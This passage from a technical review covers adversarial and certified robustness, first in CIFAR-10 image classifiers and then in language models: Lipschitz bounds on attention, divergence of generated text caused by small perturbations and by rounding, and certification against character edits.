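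Using these formulas, they trained a larger network with 300 million different generated images. It reached 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.7% under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm, compared with the previous record of 71.1% under attack. Progress since then has been slow. In Bunzel's list, the most robust network, by Amini and colleagues, reaches 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under the same attack. The CIFAR-10 networks in that list date from 2024 or earlier, so the list may miss newer results.

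The formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited images of perfect quality, whereas the record network needed somewhat more than 10²¹. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. The extrapolation is very uncertain because it spans almost nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change the curve. But it suggests that simply enlarging current methods will not solve the problem.

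More training data has improved certified accuracy considerably. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Longer training on the same images helped much less. If each doubling continued to add the same amount, going from 62% to 90% would take about six doublings, or roughly three million images, though the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. LipNeXt has since reached 81.7% at this radius using generated images.

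*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points on average. But that average covers random noise, masks, added objects and common image corruptions, so it is weak evidence about worst-case changes.

The 75.3% accuracy under attack and the 81.7% certified accuracy are not directly comparable, because the attacks allow much larger changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 allows a closer comparison. The 20 networks in Bunzel's list average 76.4% under attack at that radius, while LipNeXt certifies at most 55.8%, its result at the slightly smaller radius of 108/255. Its ordinary accuracy of 92.7% is close to the 20 networks' average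 of 91.8%. The gap of at least 20 points between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack combines the accuracy lost by requiring a proof with any successful attacks that AutoAttack missed.

### Changed images that people also misclassify

All these scores assume that the original label is still correct after the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered images. On average, their answers matched the original labels for only 64% of the images, 25 points lower than for the same images before the attack.

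The researchers counted an altered image as valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, chose the original class. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Most of the others showed no clear object.

If people correctly classified every image that the network did, their accuracy on the full set of attacked images would be 90.5%, almost the same as the predicted plateau. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%. These images therefore account for about a quarter of the network's errors, and most of the gap remains.

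Three raters from one research team are too few to establish a human limit, and the agreement with the plateau may be a coincidence. The attack targeted the network rather than the raters, so 90.5% does not measure human robustness. Removing images only from the network's errors can raise its score but not lower it, because ambiguous images to which the network still gave the original label stay in the test.

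The invalid images also weaken the argument from class separation. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in the maximum norm, but changes of 0.031 made some images look like another class to people. People can therefore see a different class after a change much smaller than the distance to the nearest example of another class in the data set. Changes within a Euclidean radius of 36/255 are much smaller, so invalid images are unlikely to explain many errors at that radius.

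### What result would settle the dispute

A single network could disprove the claim that robustness must reduce accuracy on a given data set. It would have to match the accuracy of the best ordinary networks on unaltered images and provably keep nearly all of that accuracy under any change within a stated radius and norm. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, both accuracies would have to be about 99%, well above LipNeXt's results.

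Showing that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable is harder, because the failure of one training method doesn't mean others will fail. The most direct evidence would come from having many independent raters label images altered by attacks designed to confuse people as well as networks, at each radius in use. If the raters disagreed with the original labels about as often as the best networks do, the remaining errors would be due to the test itself. If they almost always agreed with the labels, a better classifier would have to exist, and the remaining problem would be how to train it.

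Larger collections of real images could answer that question. If certified accuracy kept rising with each doubling of the data until it approached the limit set by the raters, a shortage of data would be the main cause. If it levelled off well below that limit while networks and computation also grew, the architectures or training methods would more likely be the cause.

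## Small input changes in language models

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and its layers turn these lists into a score for every token that could come next. The Lipschitz condition applies from the embeddings onwards just as it does to images, but it is harder to apply to the text itself because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

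### Distance between texts

The usual measure of distance between texts is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Every text classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition under this distance, because two different texts are at least one edit apart and a probability cannot change by more than 1. The Lipschitz constant of a class probability is therefore at most 1, but a constant of 1 is too large to certify a prediction against even a single edit.

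The Levenshtein distance also tracks meaning poorly. "The shop is now open" and "The shop is not open" differ by one letter but have opposite meanings. "You can go in, they have unlocked the doors" is dozens of edits away from "The shop is now open", yet a model given either sentence should give the same answer when asked whether the shop is open. A model that ignored every small edit would therefore get some answers wrong. With images, this problem arises only at larger distances, where the altered picture starts to look like something else.

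Whether a change matters also depends on the task. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad". A program that identifies sentence structure should treat them alike, while one that detects sentiment should not, so no single measure of distance between sentences suits both tasks.

Measuring distance between embeddings avoids the problem of discrete steps, but most points in the embedding space don't correspond to any text. A tiny change to an embedding therefore tests how stable the model's computation is, not how the model responds to anything a user could type.

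### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it computes a dot product with the other positions, uses a softmax to convert the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

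Three positions with one number each are enough to see why. Let the inputs be 0, s and −s, and let each weight be proportional to the exponential of the product of two inputs. At the first position all the products are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. If the first input rises slightly, the weights shift from −s towards s, and the output rises at a rate of

(1 + 2s²)/3.

The rate is 1 when the spread s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no single number bounds it for every s. It grows because s affects both the products that set the weights and the values that the weights average. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax's own Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, so the softmax does not cause this growth.

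The Lipschitz constant is finite when inputs are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that real inputs are always bounded because there are finitely many of them. The constant may still be very large. In the example, it is at least 67 if inputs can reach 10, and Luo notes that the known bounds grow with both sequence length and input size.

Transformers already bound the inputs to attention by normalising them. Normalisation divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, so every vector comes out the same length, apart from a learned rescaling. But when the root mean square is small, the division enlarges small changes to the vector. If it is 0.01, small changes perpendicular to the vector grow a hundredfold. Programs usually add a small constant before dividing, which limits this enlargement. According to *Training Transformers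 with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, the code for LipsFormer, an earlier Lipschitz transformer, may set this constant to zero in one place, which would rule out any Lipschitz bound.

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between positions. In the example with s = 10, this gives the two distant inputs almost no weight, and the slope at the first position falls from 67 to about 1. They proved that this version has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size if the two weight matrices used to compare positions are the same. For N tokens, their bound grows roughly as √N · log N.

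### Growth across layers

Small differences can grow in two ways in a language model, and Farid counts the steps of each separately. They can grow from layer to layer while the model processes a given text, which takes between 6 and about 100 layers. They can also grow from one generated token to the next, as each new token joins the context and the model runs through all its layers again.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied both in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so chance played no part in choosing tokens. They then added random vectors with lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005 to a prompt's embeddings and compared the runs.

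Within the layers, they computed the Jacobian of each component:

- The feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, had a worst-case sensitivity above 1 in every layer. Their average sensitivity was above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers.
- Attention also had a worst-case sensitivity above 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. A change can shift the weights as well as the values they average, and only the shift in weights can enlarge a difference beyond what the weight matrices allow.
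- Normalisation removes the part of a change that points along the vector itself and divides the rest by the vector's root mean square. It therefore shrinks changes to large vectors.
- The residual connections carry the original change forward, including the part that normalisation removed.

With all these parts acting together, a change grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers, and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to its starting size. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A constant growth factor per layer, as in the theory of random networks, would describe neither model well.

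### Growth across generated tokens

In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the two texts were identical at first. The runs differed only in their hidden states, the vectors inside the network, and this difference often shrank. Then the two runs produced different tokens. These became part of each run's context for later tokens, and the distance between the runs jumped to about its maximum within a few steps. The other 10% of pairs followed less regular patterns.

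Jaca and colleagues tested the role of attention by limiting it to the most recent tokens. With a window of one token, no information passed between positions and the texts never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, the identical new tokens pushed the altered prompt out of the window before it had any effect, so the texts stayed the same. With large windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the texts diverged after a delay. These results are good evidence that attention carries the difference forward.

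This result is much weaker evidence of chaos, because the distance between the runs often shrank and then jumped instead of growing exponentially from the start. Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted poorly. They conclude that the discrete choice of tokens prevents a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, so they count the tokens before the first difference instead. Farid cites their work as a measurement of diverging texts but lists the growth exponent of text generation as still unmeasured.

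A simple threshold could produce the same pattern without exponential growth. Suppose that 5% of a model's token choices have a margin below 0.1, spread evenly, and that a disturbance always lowers the margin by 0.001. The disturbance changes one token in 2,000 on average. A disturbance half as large changes one in 4,000, which doubles the typical number of tokens before the first change. Under exponential growth, halving the disturbance would only add a fixed number of tokens to that count. Measuring the count over a wide range of disturbance sizes would distinguish the two explanations.

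Such a test would need higher numerical precision. Jaca and colleagues used FP16, a 16-bit number format whose steps are about 0.00049 between 0.5 and 1, where most of the model's internal values lie. Most of their changes were smaller than one step, including the 0.0001 used in the window test. They report that the response was still proportional to the change at the sizes used in the main experiments, so rounding did not hide it. Rounding may still have affected when the first token differed.

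Text can also become more stable as a model generates it. Under greedy decoding, models often fall into loops that repeat a phrase. Farid measured the margins in such loops in GPT-2 and found that the smallest margin grew with each repetition before levelling off, which makes the loop harder to disturb. Farid also describes a 2026 experiment by Jones that fed the average embedding of the predicted tokens back into the model instead of a single token. Without the discrete choice, generation did show positive finite-time exponents at some settings. It may therefore be fair to call that smooth variant chaotic, but for ordinary text generation the evidence so far supports only high sensitivity at tokens with small margins.

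### Divergence from rounding alone

The same jump can occur even when the input stays the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In bfloat16 (BF16), 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

Providers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digit can change the top token when two scores are nearly equal. The same prompt can then get different answers when processed alone and in a batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same questions varied by more than ten percentage points between repeated runs with greedy decoding.

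Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different texts in the two formats, often because a single changed token altered everything after it. Different texts can still contain the same answer, so these figures overstate how often the content changed.

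Higher precision largely removes the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, and found almost no variation in accuracy with 32-bit numbers. To use less computation, Du and Khan recomputed only the final scores in 32 bits, and only when the margin was small. This raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor, but it stopped helping at batch sizes of eight or more, where errors from the earlier layers dominated. Another option is to write the software so that batch size never affects the order of the sums, which makes repeated runs identical to the last bit. These remedies reduce or remove the numerical differences, but the model remains just as sensitive to other small changes, such as a reworded prompt.

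### Changes of wording

A rewording that keeps the meaning is the closest thing in text to a faint change in an image. For example, *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers, using grading prompts that differ in details such as "Compare" versus "Your task is to compare".

Larger models are still sensitive to small changes in wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) studied multiple-choice tests in which a model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. An option can therefore be chosen because its wording is common, whether or not it is correct. The paper's remedy, ParaEval, scores several paraphrases of each option and keeps the best score. It narrowed the gap between English and Spanish results on four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, usually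 by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one. This suggests that phrasing contributed to the gap.

Other behaviour is more stable. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things they would deal with first, such as a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat when it starts to rain. Two judges had to accept each paraphrase as equivalent. Across 262 pairs of prompts, rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often the models put the living subject first. Some individual answers may still have flipped, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. But the result is consistent with the rounding experiments if small changes often alter a model's exact words but less often alter its choice between two clear options.

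### Transformers with an enforced bound

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* carries the idea of a built-in bound over to language models. After every training step, the program caps the singular values of each weight matrix. It also changes three parts of the architecture:

- An ordinary residual connection can double a difference in every block, or enlarge it 4,096 times over 12 blocks. The new version takes a weighted average of the input and the block's output, which cannot enlarge a difference if the block itself does not.
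- Attention divides its dot products by the vector dimension d instead of √d, which gives it a known bound as long as its inputs are bounded.
- The network has no normalisation layers, because the caps already keep its values small.

A transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted 60% of tokens correctly on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than that of a larger ordinary model, although the larger model may have been poorly tuned. With 145 million parameters and internet text, enforcing a bound reduced performance much more.

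| Model with 145 million parameters | Upper bound on L | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.7 | 39.4 |
| Enforced bound | 10 | 0.7 | 21.2 |
| Enforced bound | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 | 36.5 |
| Enforced bound | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 | 39.5 |

The model that matched the ordinary model's accuracy needed four times as much training text, and its bound is too large to certify robustness. Its true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. In a test on 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes.

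Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 barely limits how much replacing a word can change the model's scores. The model's embeddings have a length of at most 1, in units that adjust for the number of entries. Two perpendicular embeddings of length 1 are 1.41 apart, so under this bound, replacing one token could change the scores by up to 14. Without the bound, the change could be at most 16, because the score vectors have a length of at most 8 in the same units.

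### Certificates for edited text

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify robustness to edits to the text itself. Their method, LipsLev, bounds how much one character edit can change the lead of one class's score over another's. Replacing a character changes the network's first layer by the distance between two embeddings, and inserting or deleting one changes it by at most the length of an embedding. Multiplying this by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers limits the change per edit. Training divides each layer by its constant, so one edit can reduce the lead by at most 1. If the lead is 2.3, any two edits will leave the answer unchanged.

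The table gives results for small networks with one convolutional layer, as percentages of test texts. For each data set, it shows the version that certified the most texts against one edit.

| Task | Accuracy without edits | Under attack, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 62.2 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| Film review sentences (SST-2) | 69.7 | 45.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
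| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 5.9 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 |

The fake-news figures come from only 50 articles. On the film review sentences, the same architecture with ordinary training reached 86% to 89% accuracy, but none of its predictions could be certified. Always giving the same answer would score about 56%, so the network trained for certification lost a large part of what it could have learned.

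LipsLev's main advantage is speed. A news text has tens of thousands of possible single edits, and trying them all took 15 to 30 seconds per text, while LipsLev took less than a hundredth of a second. Checking every pair of edits was infeasible.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain why the method does not yet cover transformers. Attention has no general Lipschitz bound, and nobody has worked out how to extend the known fixes to edit distance. Tokenisation is another obstacle, because changing one letter can change how a word is split into tokens. Transformers that read single characters avoid this problem but perform poorly on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

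### Measuring distance inside the network

Sun and colleagues define a property called knowledge continuity, which measures the distance between two inputs by their hidden states in some layer, so it doesn't require a distance between texts. For each pair of inputs, they divide the difference in loss by this hidden distance, then average over pairs drawn from the data. If the average is below ε, an input within hidden distance δ of a small reference set has at most about an εδ/η chance of differing from it in loss by more than η. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and η = 1, this bound is about 5%.

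This guarantee is weaker than a Lipschitz certificate because it applies to inputs drawn at random from the data, whereas an attacker picks unusual ones. It also assumes a small change in the hidden state, but a one-word edit may cause a large change.

Penalizing the same quantity during training worked well against existing attacks. Sun and colleagues tested film-review classifiers against TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. Accuracy under attack rose from 47.9% to 75.1% for BERT (110 million parameters), from 53.9% to 89.3% for T5 (220 million), and from 63.9% to 87.8% for GPT-2 (1.5 billion). Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose by about one percentage point. The gains were mostly small on a set of deliberately difficult reasoning questions.

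The penalty focused on layers whose measurements correlated with TextFooler's success, so part of the gain may be specific to that attack. However, the gain persisted against a second attack on the same reviews. An attack designed around the penalty would be a harder test, since many image defences failed only when researchers built attacks for them.

### A test on a large model

These remedies have been shown to work only on models far smaller than those people use, and testing whether they scale requires a measure of distance between prompts that reflects meaning. For example, people could list harmless replacements for each word in a prompt, given the task. A 1,000-word prompt with ten replacements per word has 10,000 variants with one word changed, and running the model on all of them would show whether any changes its answer. There are about 50 million variants with two words changed,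 so a certificate would save a great deal of computation once two or more words can change.

Researchers could train pairs of models at several sizes, from 145 million to tens of billions of parameters. Both models in a pair would have equal accuracy, but only one would have an enforced Lipschitz bound. For each pair, researchers would measure the share of answers that the bound certifies as stable under one replacement, and compare it with the share that the full search finds stable. If the two shares stayed close as the models grew, the method would scale. If equal accuracy still required bounds like 10²⁶⁴, the certified share would be zero. If the search still found the bounded models more stable than the ordinary ones, the constraint would be useful for training but not for proving stability.
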